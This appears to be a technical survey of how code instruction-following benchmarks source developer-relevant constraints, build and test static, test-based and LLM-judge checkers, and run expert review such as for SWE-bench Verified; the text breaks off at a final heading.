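2. **Difficulty.** They tested the remaining instructions on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, using a set of hard programming tasks. They removed an instruction if the model followed it more than 90% of the time and solved as many tasks as before. They reviewed borderline cases by hand.
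3. **Expert review.** Members of the author team with experience in coding research checked the final set for clarity and real-world relevance.

A linter rule shows that some developers cared enough to write and maintain it, but not that anyone would ask a model to follow it. One VeriCode instruction requires the exception name `OSError` instead of older aliases such as `IOError`. The aliases still work, and Ruff can replace them automatically, so a developer who dislikes them has little reason to mention them in a prompt.

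A benchmark can also take a rule from industry but set it to a value that departs from normal practice. For line length, VeriCode recommends 79 or 88 characters, the limits in Python's official style guide and in a popular formatting tool. For branches per function, however, it recommends a limit of two to four, with two as the default, to make the test challenging. A loop with one `if` and one `else` inside it already has three branches.

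The instructions about surrounding text, such as adding an explanation in JSON after the code, don't correspond to any linter rule. For instructions that do, benchmark builders could get better evidence of what developers care about by counting how many projects enable each rule in their Ruff settings and recording the limits they set.

After finalizing the list, Zhong and colleagues used a language model to choose constraints for each task. The model went through all 30 once, in random order, and accepted only those that related to the request, could plausibly affect the code, and didn't contradict any constraint it had already accepted. Each task received five constraints.

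The model also fills in settings such as the line length. A simple program then deletes any setting that the instruction doesn't define and replaces invalid values with defaults. The team tried Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro in this role, and the two chose similar mixes of instructions. The team picked Claude because 0.96% of its settings were invalid, against 2.47% for Gemini. These rates don't measure whether a setting suits the task, since a limit of two branches is valid even for a task that clearly needs five.

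To check relevance, two authors reviewed 500 of the chosen instructions, covering 100 tasks, and judged every one relevant and free of conflicts. They attribute this partly to the fact that most of the instructions suit almost any code. Some generic constraints, such as type annotations, are useful, but a perfect score on a list made up mostly of them doesn't show that the selector can recognize a bad fit. A harder test would add constraints that plainly don't belong, such as a `pathlib` rule for a task without files, and count how many the selector rejects.

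VeriCode's notes also advise against using the `pathlib` instruction for code that calls `open()`, even though the instruction is most relevant to code that opens files, because some test suites replace `open()` with a simulated version and then fail correct answers.

Only members of the author team checked the instructions or their selection. People who have built a list together probably share a view of what belongs on it, and research experience differs from years of maintaining a product. Ratings from a few outside developers, with some deliberately useless instructions mixed in, would have provided more independent evidence that developers want these instructions followed.

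### What difficulty filtering removes

Removing easy constraints from a benchmark could also remove many of developers' most common requests. Models learn from code that developers wrote, so they should pick up the most common habits first, and the constraints that developers want most may therefore be the easiest for models to meet. Benchmark builders still have a good reason to filter by difficulty, since a constraint that every model meets can't distinguish between models.

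Including only hard constraints in a benchmark can change what a score means. Suppose 80% of the constraints developers request are easy and a model meets them 98% of the time, while the other 20% are hard and it meets them 70% of the time. The model would meet 92.4% of constraints on a realistic mix, but only 70% on a benchmark made up of the hard ones. If each task had five independent constraints, the model would meet all five (strict satisfaction) in about 67% of tasks on the realistic mix and 17% on the hard one.

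Claude 4 Opus met all five constraints on 46.75% of SWE-IF's everyday programming tasks, the best single-prompt result that Zhong and colleagues highlight. That figure mostly reflects constraints that an earlier filter selected for being hard, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would satisfy an ordinary developer with five requests. The filter kept instructions that Gemini 2.5 Flash in particular had trouble with, which may have lowered that model's score relative to the other 30 models in the comparison.

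Some easy constraints remained despite the filtering. On the everyday tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash itself met 96% of the error-handling instructions and 98% of the library instructions. Six other leading models scored between 98% and 100% on both. The same seven models met only 52% to 81% of the documentation instructions. The paper doesn't explain why the easy ones remained. Some may have lowered the number of tasks solved, which would exempt them from removal, or the authors may have kept them as borderline cases.

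These high scores may also overstate how well models follow constraints. An answer that never mentions an exception passes the `OSError` check automatically. In this case, the constraint looks easy because it fits the task poorly, so benchmark builders should check fit before they measure difficulty.

A benchmark can keep its common, easy constraints and report results on them separately from the hard ones. Results on the easy set would show whether new models still do what developers ask for most, while the ranking would use results on the hard set.

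### Asking developers directly

For CodeAlignBench, Mehralian and colleagues at Apple started from developers' preferences rather than from a set of rules. They recruited ten developers each for Python, Java and JavaScript, with 3 to 16 years of experience. Each developer saw pairs of solutions to contest problems, all written by language models and all passing the tests. The developer picked the better solution in each pair, by any standard they liked, and wrote an instruction that would improve the other. They could also say that they had no preference or no clear reason for it. The researchers repeated five tasks and discarded the responses of anyone who chose inconsistently.

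The researchers and a language model then grouped the responses into categories. The model also marked responses general enough to reuse, such as "use more descriptive names" rather than a request to rename one particular function. Human annotators then removed instructions that were too specific, contradictory or ambiguous. This left 228 instructions, although the paper's counts by type don't add up to that number.

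CodeAlignBench then checks separately whether each instruction suits a given piece of code. Each instruction has its own `is_applicable` function for this, and a `verify` function that checks whether an answer followed the instruction. For example, "Avoid recursion" applies only to code that uses recursion (functions that call themselves). Some of these functions follow fixed rules and others call a language model. The researchers compared the model's `verify` verdicts with human judgments and found agreement in 26 of 30 cases, but they report no such check for `is_applicable`, so its accuracy is unknown.

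In one of the benchmark's two settings, an instruction can also pass the check and still not suit the tested model's solution. The pipeline chooses the instruction to suit an existing solution, but the tested model receives only the problem and the instruction. If the model would not have used recursion anyway, it satisfies "avoid recursion" without changing its approach.

Developers also made opposing requests. Some wanted comments added to complex code, while others wanted unnecessary comments removed. Some wanted small helper functions folded into the main code, while others wanted the logic divided into functions. Each request can be right for a particular program, but none is a general preference. The benchmark samples evenly across broad types of instruction, so how often an instruction appears does not reflect how many developers wanted it. It would help to publish how many developers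 asked for each constraint and how many asked for its opposite.

The study's design also limits which requests developers were likely to make. Nobody has to maintain a contest solution, so developers had little reason to think about logging, security or compatibility with other code. Because both solutions already passed the tests, only 6 of the 228 instructions concern correctness, the category that includes handling edge cases. Benchmark builders who took their constraints only from this catalogue would probably underrate error handling.

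### Requests in project history

Code review records what developers asked for in code they would have to maintain. A contributor proposes a change, called a pull request, and other developers comment on it before accepting it. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Shield, a benchmark built from such comments. One of its constraints, from the Python web framework Django, requires a file-locking function to catch only `BlockingIOError`, because catching the broader `OSError` could break compatibility with existing behaviour.

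A language model reads the comments six at a time and extracts individual design suggestions. To check whether the contributor acted on each one, the pipeline compares the lines under discussion with the final version, and a model judges whether the old code violated the suggestion and the new code follows it. Finally, the pipeline merges related suggestions into constraints, each with a description of the problem, one or more acceptable solutions, and the conditions under which each solution applies. SWE-Shield excludes simple style rules, so it covers much that a linter can't check.

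This produced 10,885 constraints. The pipeline linked some of them to issues (bug reports and feature requests) in two existing benchmarks. Each linked constraint either came from the review of the issue's fix or had text that resembled a description of the fix. Yu and colleagues then ran three manual checks.

| Question | Reviewers and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the extracted constraint valid? | Two developers with over five years' experience; 374 of the 10,885 constraints | 90.4% valid; kappa 0.74 |
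| Does the constraint belong with this issue? | Two annotators with over four years' experience, plus a third for disagreements; all 2,458 links | 1,787 kept (72.7%); kappa 0.78 |
| Is the LLM judge's verdict on a patch right? | Two developers with over five years' experience; 318 of 1,842 patches | 80.8% agreement; kappa 0.79 |

(A patch is a proposed change to the code.)

Reviewers rejected about one in ten constraints in the first check but more than one in four links in the second. The second check also covered the quality of the constraint, so poor fit may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference suggests that a real request from one part of a project often doesn't suit another, even when a model rates the two as similar. Reviewers checked every link, so the rejected ones never reached the benchmark. Checking only a sample would have shown roughly how common bad links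 were but left the unchecked ones in the benchmark.

The kappa of 0.79 in the last row seems too high. The judge has three possible verdicts (satisfied, violated and not applicable), so an agreement of 80.8% can't produce a kappa above about 0.72. The 0.79 may instead describe agreement between the two developers.

A review comment is strong evidence that someone wanted a change, but that person may have meant it only for one project or one case. Yu and colleagues found that some patches developers had accepted violated relevant design constraints, so projects don't always enforce these constraints. The pipeline keeps suggestions that contributors didn't adopt, as possible material for alternative solutions.

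In the main SWE-Shield experiment, the agents see the issue but not the constraints, so the experiment tests whether they can work out a project's unwritten expectations. Benchmark builders who want to test whether agents follow stated requirements would have to put the constraints in the task text. When the researchers showed the agents the constraints and asked for a revision, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches with at least one violation fell from 37% to 31%.

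### Rules that projects write down

Written policies require less interpretation than review comments. *SWE-CC*, the benchmark in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), takes its rules from projects' instructions to contributors. Each rule must apply to something the agent itself does, its effects must leave evidence that a checker can inspect, and it must be mandatory. The last condition is a useful test of whether developers care about a rule, because it excludes what a project only recommends.

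Many projects now also write instructions specifically for coding agents, in files named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) found such files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories. An estimated 74.4% of the projects with these files had rules about code conventions and quality, and 48.2% had rules about writing tests. This is better evidence for VeriCode's general approach than the existence of a linter rule, because these developers addressed their style rules to a model. It doesn't show that they wanted any particular one of VeriCode's 30 constraints.

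The estimates depend on how language models sorted the statements by subject. When Zarzycki labeled a sample of 60 by hand, his subject areas matched the models' only 43% to 50% of the time, although the models' labels closely matched each other. The text may not always come from developers either. About a third of the instruction sets contained traces of a generator, a tool or text shared with other projects, or began in a commit that carried an AI tool's mark. Developers later edited most of these sets, but benchmark builders who mine them could still collect preferences that came from a model instead of from developers.

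Projects also contradict each other. Among files with rules on commit messages (the notes that accompany each change), 7.4% prohibit crediting an AI tool and 3.5% require it. A benchmark task could reasonably include either rule if it presented the rule as a particular project's policy, but neither has enough support to be a general standard for good code.

### What human votes show about a set of constraints

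Zhong and colleagues compared their constraints as a set with human preferences, using LMArena's coding ratings, which summarize more than 800,000 votes. For each model they combined two results from SWE-IF:

$$\text{Score} = \alpha \cdot \text{IF} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{Func}$$

IF is the share of tasks on which the model followed a single added instruction, Func is the share of the original tasks that it solved, and α is the weight on instruction following. On everyday programming tasks, the score correlated best with the ratings at α = 0.4 by Pearson's correlation, which compares values, and at α = 0.7 by Spearman's, which compares rankings. Instruction following alone matched the ranking better than correctness alone on these tasks, while the reverse was true on contest problems.

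This is evidence that the 30 constraints as a set measure something that correctness misses and that correlates with people's preferences. However, part of the mix's advantage is guaranteed. Setting α to 0 or 1 reduces the score to one of the two results, so the best mix can never do worse than either alone. The researchers also chose α using the same models for which they report the correlation. A stronger test would choose α using some models and predict the ratings of others.

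The correlation with LMArena votes can't justify any single constraint. Each model has one IF score, averaged over many instructions, and that average could correlate with the votes even if some of the instructions were useless. The LMArena voters judged answers to their own requests and never saw VeriCode's constraints. Strong models also tend to be good at many things. If they were better at putting a digit in every variable name, scores on that rule would correlate with the votes too, even though no voter wanted it. Dropping one constraint and recalculating wouldn't help much, because with only about 30 models the change would be hard to distinguish from chance.

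Mittal and colleagues come closer to separating the effects of individual criteria. A language model judges which answer in each pair does better on each criterion, such as error handling or clarity. A logistic regression, which predicts a choice between two options, then estimates how much each criterion contributes to developers' choices. But their criteria are much broader than a typical constraint, and the estimate for one criterion can include the effect of something else that tends to accompany it.

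A direct test would show developers two correct versions of the same answer that differ only in whether they meet the constraint. The developers, who wouldn't have seen the constraint, would choose the version they would rather accept. If 60 of 100 developers chose the compliant version, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 70%, which barely rules out indifference. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 370 choices per constraint, or around 11,000 for a list of 30. Builders could save this test for constraints that have only weak evidence from other sources, such as the two-branch limit.

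## Making each constraint checkable and testing the checker

A constraint that developers want still needs a checker, which can be static analysis, a test or an LLM judge. Static analysis examines the code without running it, usually by parsing it into a syntax tree (an outline of every definition, call and loop).

| Checker | What it can decide | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | What the code contains, such as annotations, imports or a call to `max` | Usually can't tell what the code will do when it runs |
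| Test | What the code does on the inputs tried, such as raising `ValueError` for an empty list | Doesn't show how the code is written or what it does on other inputs |
| LLM judge | Questions of meaning, such as whether a comment explains its function | Can be wrong, and can change its verdict between runs |

### Choosing a checker

The choice of checker depends on what evidence would show whether the code meets the constraint. Static analysis is enough for type annotations because they appear in the code. A test is better for "Raise a `ValueError` for an empty list" because this constraint describes behaviour. A static rule that searches for `raise ValueError` would also pass a function that raises the error for every list except an empty one.

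*ContextCov* (2026), a system that turns written project rules into checks, sorts the rules in a similar way. It converts rules about source code into searches of the syntax tree, rules about a project's architecture into checks on its dependency graph, and rules about commands into checks on the commands' arguments.

MultiCodeIF, presented in *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025), has 27 types of constraint. It checks 16 with static rules and 11 with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Some of these choices are questionable. A static rule checks that a list holds no more than 100 elements, but a list's length often depends on the input, in which case only a test can check it. The judge decides whether variables are declared at the top of a function, which a parser could check.

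Using the wrong checker for a constraint can be worse than having a language model judge every constraint. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents NSVIF, a system that checks whether a text follows its instructions. A language model sorts the constraints into logical ones, for which it writes checking code, and semantic ones, which it judges itself. With GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, NSVIF reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 94.8%, against 69.1% for the same model as a plain judge. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, NSVIF scored 37.3%, against 66.6% for the plain judge. GPT-4o-mini misclassified constraints in 508 of 820 cases. For example, it treated a text's topic as a logical constraint and wrote code that searched for a keyword.

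### A verifiable constraint can have a faulty checker

Even when a constraint is verifiable in principle, a benchmark's checker may get it wrong. *StaAgent* (Nnorom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found such errors in five widely used static analyzers. One rule it describes warns against taking the absolute value of a Java hash code, because for one possible value the result overflows and stays negative.

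For each rule, a language model wrote a short program containing the bug that the rule should catch. It then rewrote the program without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming a variable or adding a branch that never runs. If the analyzer gave different verdicts on the two versions, one verdict had to be wrong. This exposed 64 faulty rules. When the paper appeared, the tools' developers had fixed two and confirmed three more. These results are a good reason to test linter-backed checkers like VeriCode's, but the study left out style rules, so it gives no error rate for those checkers.

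Checkers that run code can be faulty too. For *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 267 tasks from existing benchmarks for AI agents and discarded 45 because the original grading was defective. In 35 of these, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

### Worked example: no built-in sorting functions

One of Gunnu and colleagues' sample constraints is to write the solution "without using any built-in sorting functions". Their LLM judge grades it, but a syntax tree should be able to settle it. Suppose the task is to write a function `rank` that returns a list of marks from lowest to highest. A first checker might look at the name of every function that the code calls:

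```
BANNED = {"sorted", "sort"}

check(code):
    tree = parse(code)
    for each call in tree:
        name = last part of the called name     # "sort" in marks.sort()
        if name is in BANNED: return FAIL
    return PASS
```

The reference solution takes the marks one at a time and inserts each at the right place in a new list:

```python
def rank(marks):
    result = []
    for mark in marks:
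        i = 0
        while i < len(result) and result[i] < mark:
            i += 1
        result.insert(i, mark)
    return result
```

The table shows the checker's verdicts on this solution and six others. The last column gives the verdicts after the repairs described below.

| Answer | Right verdict | First checker | Repaired checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insertion loop above | Pass | Pass | Pass |
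| `return sorted(marks)` | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| `marks.sort()`, then `return marks` | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| `order = sorted`, then `return order(marks)` | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Fail |
| `return numpy.sort(marks).tolist()` | Unclear | Fail | Fail |
| The insertion loop in the model's own function named `sort` | Pass | Fail (wrong) | Pass |
| The model's own function named `sort`, which calls `values.sort()` | Fail | Fail | Fail |

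The alias produces a false pass because the code calls `order`, which is not on the banned list. The model's own `sort` function produces a false failure because the checker checks only the name.

The NumPy answer shows that the constraint's wording is ambiguous. NumPy is a separate package, so a strict reader would say that its sorting function isn't built in, but a developer who wanted a hand-written algorithm would disagree. No checker can resolve that ambiguity, so the constraint needs new wording, such as "Do not use `sorted`, or any `sort` function or method that your own code does not define." The NumPy answer clearly fails this version.

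The repaired checker looks at every use of a name, not just at calls, and it treats functions and methods separately:

```
check(code):
    tree = parse(code)
    if tree imports a name in BANNED: return FAIL
    for each plain name that tree reads:         # sorted, sort
        if name is in BANNED and tree does not define it: return FAIL
    for each attribute that tree reads:          # marks.sort, numpy.sort
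        if attribute is in BANNED:
            if no class in tree defines it: return FAIL
            return REVIEW
    return PASS
```

The line `order = sorted` now fails because it reads the name `sorted`. The last answer in the table shows why the checker must distinguish functions from methods. If it accepted every use of `sort` in code that defines a function called `sort`, a model could call the list's own `sort` method inside that function and still pass. The checker returns `REVIEW` for answers that define a class with a `sort` method, because it can't always tell from the tree alone whether `x.sort()` calls that method or the list's. A person should review those answers.

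The checker will still miss a program that assembles the method's name while it runs, as in `getattr(marks, "so" + "rt")()`. The new wording also allows `heapq.nsmallest(len(marks), marks)`, from Python's standard library, which returns the marks in order. Builders who want to exclude it could add a separate constraint against importing modules.

Static analysis is the better choice here, despite its gaps. A test could catch some of these tricks by replacing `sorted` with a function that raises an error, but Python doesn't allow programs to replace the `sort` method of ordinary lists. The test would also fail answers that call a library function that uses `sorted` internally.

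### A two-sided acceptance test

Before builders use a checker, they should run it on at least three answers:

1. **The reference solution, which must pass.** This exposes a checker that rejects everything.
2. **A correct solution written differently, which must also pass.** This exposes a checker that accepts only code resembling the reference.
3. **A minimal violation, which must fail.** This is a correct solution changed just enough to break the constraint, and it exposes a checker that accepts everything.

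All three should pass the functional tests, so that only the constraint separates the violation from the other two. Yin and colleagues similarly require their own test cases to expose a grader that always accepts, one that always rejects and one that accepts only the reference.

Three answers are the minimum for testing a checker. The first sorting checker would have passed this test if the answers were the insertion loop, a loop that repeatedly removes the smallest mark, and a call to `sorted`. Its two errors appear only when it is tested on the alias and the model's own `sort` function. Builders should therefore add a case for each likely way of breaking the constraint and one for each permitted feature that resembles a violation.

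Mutation testing shows whether the set has gaps. The builders change or delete one condition in the checker and rerun it, and at least one verdict should change. If they deleted the import line from the repaired sorting checker, none of the seven verdicts in the table would change, so the set needs another answer, such as one that begins with `from numpy import sort as order`. Yin and colleagues kept a task only if its test cases detected every such change to its grader.

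Their main experiment shows why testing a checker on correct solutions matters as much as testing it on violations. They asked 19 models to write graders for 222 agent tasks and ran the graders on 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid solutions. Depending on the model, the graders rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions, averaged over tasks, but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. Even GPT-6 Astra, which did best overall in the common setup, wrote graders that accepted only 67% of valid solutions. These graders had to judge whole tasks, so a checker for a single constraint should be easier to write.

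In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, between 88% and 96% of the wrong rejections came from graders that rejected every solution to their task, including the reference solution. Running these graders on the reference solution would have exposed all of them. The models had no reference solution to try, but benchmark builders often have one.

Testing a grader on a solution written by the same model that wrote the grader may not be enough. Two graders for a task in Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, rejected all four valid solutions because they forbade changes in a Matplotlib folder where the task allowed them. The model had tested its graders on solutions that it meant to be correct, and these passed. But they changed files in other folders, so more tests of that kind would not have exposed the error. The authors recommend tracing every condition in a grader back to the task,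 then testing the grader on a solution that varies something the task leaves open.

Some builders test only whether a checker accepts a correct answer, and not whether it rejects a wrong one. In *IFEvalCode*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give each task one function that tests correctness and another that checks the constraints. When they generate training data with a language model, they keep an example only if its answer passes both. This removes checkers that wrongly reject the answer but would not catch a checker that accepts everything.

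The scores on their human-written benchmark also raise a question about its checkers. No model met the constraints on more than 7% of the C# tasks in English, while two models reached 53% on shell scripts. The C# constraints may be harder, but overly strict checkers would produce the same pattern. Running each C# checker on a compliant solution would help distinguish between these explanations.

In *Specification Before Generation*, Dhuri (2026) used nine syntax-tree checkers to look for mistakes such as using floating-point numbers for money, which can introduce rounding errors. Before collecting any answers, Dhuri confirmed that the checkers flagged known-bad programs and passed known-good ones. Each of the 50 tasks also had a weak solution that had to trigger its assigned checkers and a strong one that had to pass all nine. Dhuri found two errors in the checkers during development and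 kept the cases that exposed them as permanent tests.

After the experiment, Dhuri reviewed 18 of the 171 flags and judged all of them correct. With a sample that small, the true share of correct flags could still be as low as about 85%. The review covered only flagged code, so it could not measure how many violations were missed. Dhuri accepted missed violations to avoid false flags. That tradeoff is reasonable for comparing two prompts on the same model, provided the misses affect both prompts about equally. In a benchmark that ranks models, the misses could favour models whose violations take unusual forms.

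Builders should report both of a checker's error rates. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) does this for its verifier, which accepted 277 of 334 correct programs (83%) and rejected 856 of 926 incorrect ones (92%). Incorrect programs outnumbered correct ones by nearly three to one, so about a fifth of the programs it accepted were wrong. A single average can also hide a high error rate of one kind. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write static-analysis checkers, requires those checkers to control false alarms, however good their other results are.

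### How VIFBench produces violations

Writing violations by hand takes time, and benchmark builders may not think of the ones that models commit. Su and colleagues instead generate violations for VIFBench, a benchmark that tests systems for checking whether a text follows its instructions. Of its 820 cases, 391 contain an output that follows the instructions and 429 contain one that violates them. The tasks are English writing assignments with 2 to 10 constraints, such as a topic, a tone, a word count and a list of forbidden words.

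GPT-4.1 produces a satisfying output by writing a text and revising it until it passes programs that check the logical constraints. To get a violating output, the researchers remove a logical constraint from the instruction, have GPT-4.1 follow the shortened version, and compare the result with the full instruction. If the text still satisfies the removed constraint, the model tries again, with at most five attempts.

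The same method would suit code. If builders gave a model the ranking task without the ban on sorting functions, it would probably call `sorted` or `marks.sort()`. By repeating this with many models and tasks, they would collect the common kinds of violations.

However, these violations often break other constraints too, because removing a constraint produces a completely new text. A checker could then reject the text for the wrong reason. Each instruction in VIFBench also has only one output, either satisfying or violating. To test a checker, builders should collect both kinds of output for every constraint and add some violations made by editing a finished solution.

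A person should also confirm the labels on the test cases. If builders label them with the checker they want to test, its errors will look like correct verdicts. In VIFBench, programs label the logical constraints, while the authors reviewed tone and topic in a 10% sample.

The results show that testing a checker only on satisfying outputs can be misleading. GPT-4.1, used as a plain judge with two examples in its prompt, wrongly failed only 2 of the 391 satisfying outputs but wrongly passed 347 of the 429 violating ones (81%). An automatically optimized prompt reduced the false passes to 41 but raised the false failures to 173. NSVIF, which used code for the logical constraints, had 23 false passes and 18 false failures. The comparison favours code, since most of the constraint types concern things a program can easily count or search for.

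### Realistic tasks or guaranteed answers

MultiCodeIF trades some certainty in grading for realistic tasks. It started with more than 1,400 pieces of code from public repositories. GPT-4-Turbo wrote each new task from a piece of code, a constraint, some examples and the script that would check the constraint. Seeing the script presumably steered it towards tasks that the script could grade. After near-duplicates were removed and people reviewed the rest, the benchmark had 2,021 tasks in 14 programming languages, with constraints on libraries, data structures, naming and much else.

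The tested models write their own programs, so the scripts must work on code that their writers never saw. The MultiCodeIF paper reports no accuracy test of the scripts. The scores cover only the constraints, so a program that doesn't work can still get full marks.

Dreyfuss, Abu Nassar and colleagues (2025), in *PACIFIC*, avoid this uncertainty by computing the right answer in advance. Their building blocks are small operations, each stored both as a description and as working code. The generator picks a starting value, chains several operations together and runs them. The tested model must work out the results without running any code, and the grader only has to compare its answers with the stored ones. A chain of four operations might look like this:

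| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Start | 4 |
| Next perfect square | 9 |
| Next prime number | 11 |
| Day of the week for the remainder after dividing by 7, with Sunday as 0 | thursday |
| Move each letter back by one | sgtqrczx |

This grading is fast, inexpensive and repeatable, and new chains are easy to generate if old ones leak into training data. But the tested model never writes a program, so the method can't test constraints on how to write code, such as type annotations, banned functions or error handling. It also uses tasks that few developers need, such as shifting the letters in the name of a weekday.

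A simple comparison also produces errors. Most of the mistakes by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, came from breaking the required answer format. The stored answer is correct only if the code matches the description. For example, −1 mod 7 is 6 in Python but −1 in C++ and Java, so if a chain passed −1 to the weekday operation, the description alone wouldn't determine the right answer.

Builders of ordinary code benchmarks can still use this approach for constraints on behaviour. If a constraint requires results rounded to two decimal places, they can run the reference solution on many inputs and store its outputs. They need a different checker for constraints on how the code is written.

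### Rewording a constraint to avoid a judge

Many constraints seem to need an LLM judge only because of how they are worded. Huang and colleagues tell their constraint-writing model to write only constraints that can be checked from the syntax tree alone, without running the code or reasoning about its performance or meaning. Benchmark builders who also use tests can relax this rule, since a test can measure behaviour and some kinds of performance. The examples below come from Gunnu and colleagues.

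| Original, shortened | Rewording | Checker | What the rewording loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle empty matrices gracefully and return 0 | "Return 0 for an empty matrix." | Test | Almost nothing |
| The time complexity should be O(n log n) | "Sort 10,000 shuffled items with at most one million comparisons." | Test | Any guarantee for other inputs |
| Mask the password during entry | "Read the password with `getpass.getpass`." | Static analysis | Other ways of masking it |
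| Comment each function, explaining its purpose and logic clearly | "Give every function a docstring." | Static analysis | Whether the docstring explains anything |

For the second constraint, the test can use items that count how often the program compares them. Merge sort, a standard O(n log n) method, needs at most about 133,000 comparisons for 10,000 items, while the insertion loop above needs about 25 million on average, so a limit of one million easily separates them. The reworded password constraint rules out some good solutions, but this restriction is stated in the task. If only the checker required `getpass`, the test would be overspecified.

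The last rewording loses most of what the developer wanted, so a judge is still worth using there. A judge is also worth using for constraints that require descriptive names or code that follows the style of an example. Builders can still narrow the judge's job. For example, a static rule can confirm that every function has a docstring, so the judge only has to decide whether each docstring explains its function.

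The judge should also receive the code directly from the file. All 23 of NSVIF's false passes with GPT-4.1 happened because the model altered the text while copying it into the checking program, and the altered version satisfied the instruction.

A judge needs the same acceptance test as any other checker. For the docstring constraint, it should accept two accurate docstrings with different wording and reject a fluent docstring that describes a different function.

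## Expert review: procedures, costs and what reviewers miss

A checker can pass its acceptance test and still require a detail that the task never states. The person who wrote the task and the checker may not notice, so benchmark builders ask other people to review the items. They must decide who the reviewers are, what each one sees and in what order, how many opinions an item needs, and what to do when reviewers disagree.

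One well-documented review covered SWE-bench, a benchmark without added constraints. The benchmark gives a model an issue from one of 12 Python projects, along with the project's code, and grades the model's fix with hidden tests from the developers' own fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which explains why the company reviewed it, describes a task in which a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that the `copy` setting has no effect. The tests accept a fix only if it raises a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers chose in a discussion the model can't see. A checker for a code constraint can also be overspecified, requiring details that the model isn't given.

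### SWE-bench Verified: any objection removes the task

OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience. Its engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks, and every candidate had to pass a test based on those tasks. The reviewers weren't necessarily experts in the 12 projects, but they had time to get to know each one. They examined 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, and three people labelled each task separately.

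OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* gave them these steps:

1. Open the pull request, which contains the developers' solution, and become familiar with it.
2. Read the issue without following links or reading the discussion below it. Rate it from 0 (clear) to 3 (almost impossible to understand).
3. Study the solution and the tests. Rate from 0 to 3 how likely the tests are to reject reasonable solutions.
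4. Estimate how long the fix would take, report any other major problem, and rate your own confidence from 1 to 5.

Reviewers had to justify each of the first two ratings in at least 100 characters. The form had no rating for tests that accept wrong solutions, so reviewers could only report them as an "other" problem. Builders who review checkers should ask both whether they accept wrong solutions and whether they reject correct ones.

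A rating of 2 or 3 meant a serious defect, and OpenAI used the worst of each task's three ratings, so one such rating was enough to remove a task. At least one reviewer found the issue unclear in 38.3% of tasks and the tests unfair in 61.1%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other problems. About 540 remained, and it kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably "overzealous" but preferred losing sound tasks to keeping bad ones.

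### One objection or a majority

Requiring more reviewers to object before an item is removed keeps more sound items but also more defective ones. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 items are defective, and that each reviewer flags 70% of the defective items and 15% of the sound ones. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the removal rules compare as follows.

| Rule for removing an item | Defects missed | Sound items lost | Defective share of what remains |
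|---|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer objects | 60 | 120 | 8.1% |
| Either of two objects | 18 | 222 | 3.0% |
| Any of three objects | 5 | 309 | 1.1% |
| At least two of three object | 43 | 49 | 5.4% |
| All three object | 131 | 3 | 14.1% |

The rule for combining reviewers' judgments also made a large difference in OpenAI's data. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), which presents a tool for labelling such tasks, reports how many tasks OpenAI's reviewers agreed on unanimously. These counts imply that all three reviewers objected to the tests in about 19% of tasks, while at least one did in 61%. For unclear issues, the figures are about 4% and 38%.

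In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) measured the reviewers' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but works for any number of raters. Alpha was 0.41 for the tests and 0.21 or 0.24 for clarity (the paper gives both figures). Combined with the unanimous counts, an alpha of 0.41 implies that a majority of reviewers objected to the tests in roughly 35% to 41% of tasks.

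A strict rule may also remove different kinds of tasks from those it keeps. Reviewers estimated that 22.2% of the original tasks, or about 377, would take an hour or more. OpenAI kept as many of these as possible, but only 45 (about 12%) remained, compared with about 37% of the shorter tasks. Long tasks may have more defects, but they also give reviewers more to object to. However, OpenAI found that scores rose within groups of tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the review removed impossible tasks and didn't just make the benchmark easier.

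The table makes the any-objection rule look better than it is, because it assumes that reviewers miss different defects. Suppose instead that no reviewer can see 40 of the 200 defects, and that each reviewer catches 87.5% of the others, which still gives a recall of 70%. Removing an item after any objection now misses 40 defects, while a majority vote misses 47. The any-objection rule catches only seven more defects, but it still removes 309 sound items, while a majority vote removes 49.

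Some defects in SWE-bench seem to have escaped all three reviewers. For *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, two of the researchers reread the 981 tasks on whose tests the reviewers had agreed. They removed 148, mainly because the reviewers had accepted a test that required an exact error message missing from the task. The counts suggest that all 148 came from the roughly 660 tasks that every reviewer had passed, which would be 22% of those tasks. Yet the reviewers had been told to check for unmentioned error messages, which their instructions listed among the most common problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also reports material defects in 59.4% of 138 difficult tasks that had survived the screening.

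Builders who can easily produce more candidates, such as constraints written by a language model, can drop an item after one objection. When items take more work to produce, a moderator could instead read the reviewer's reasons and either repair the item, remove it or overrule the objection. Oliva and colleagues estimate that a moderator would have added 25% to the work of their campaign, which used two reviewers per task. A third reviewer would have added about 50%.

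### Multi-SWE-bench: two reviewers agree on a label

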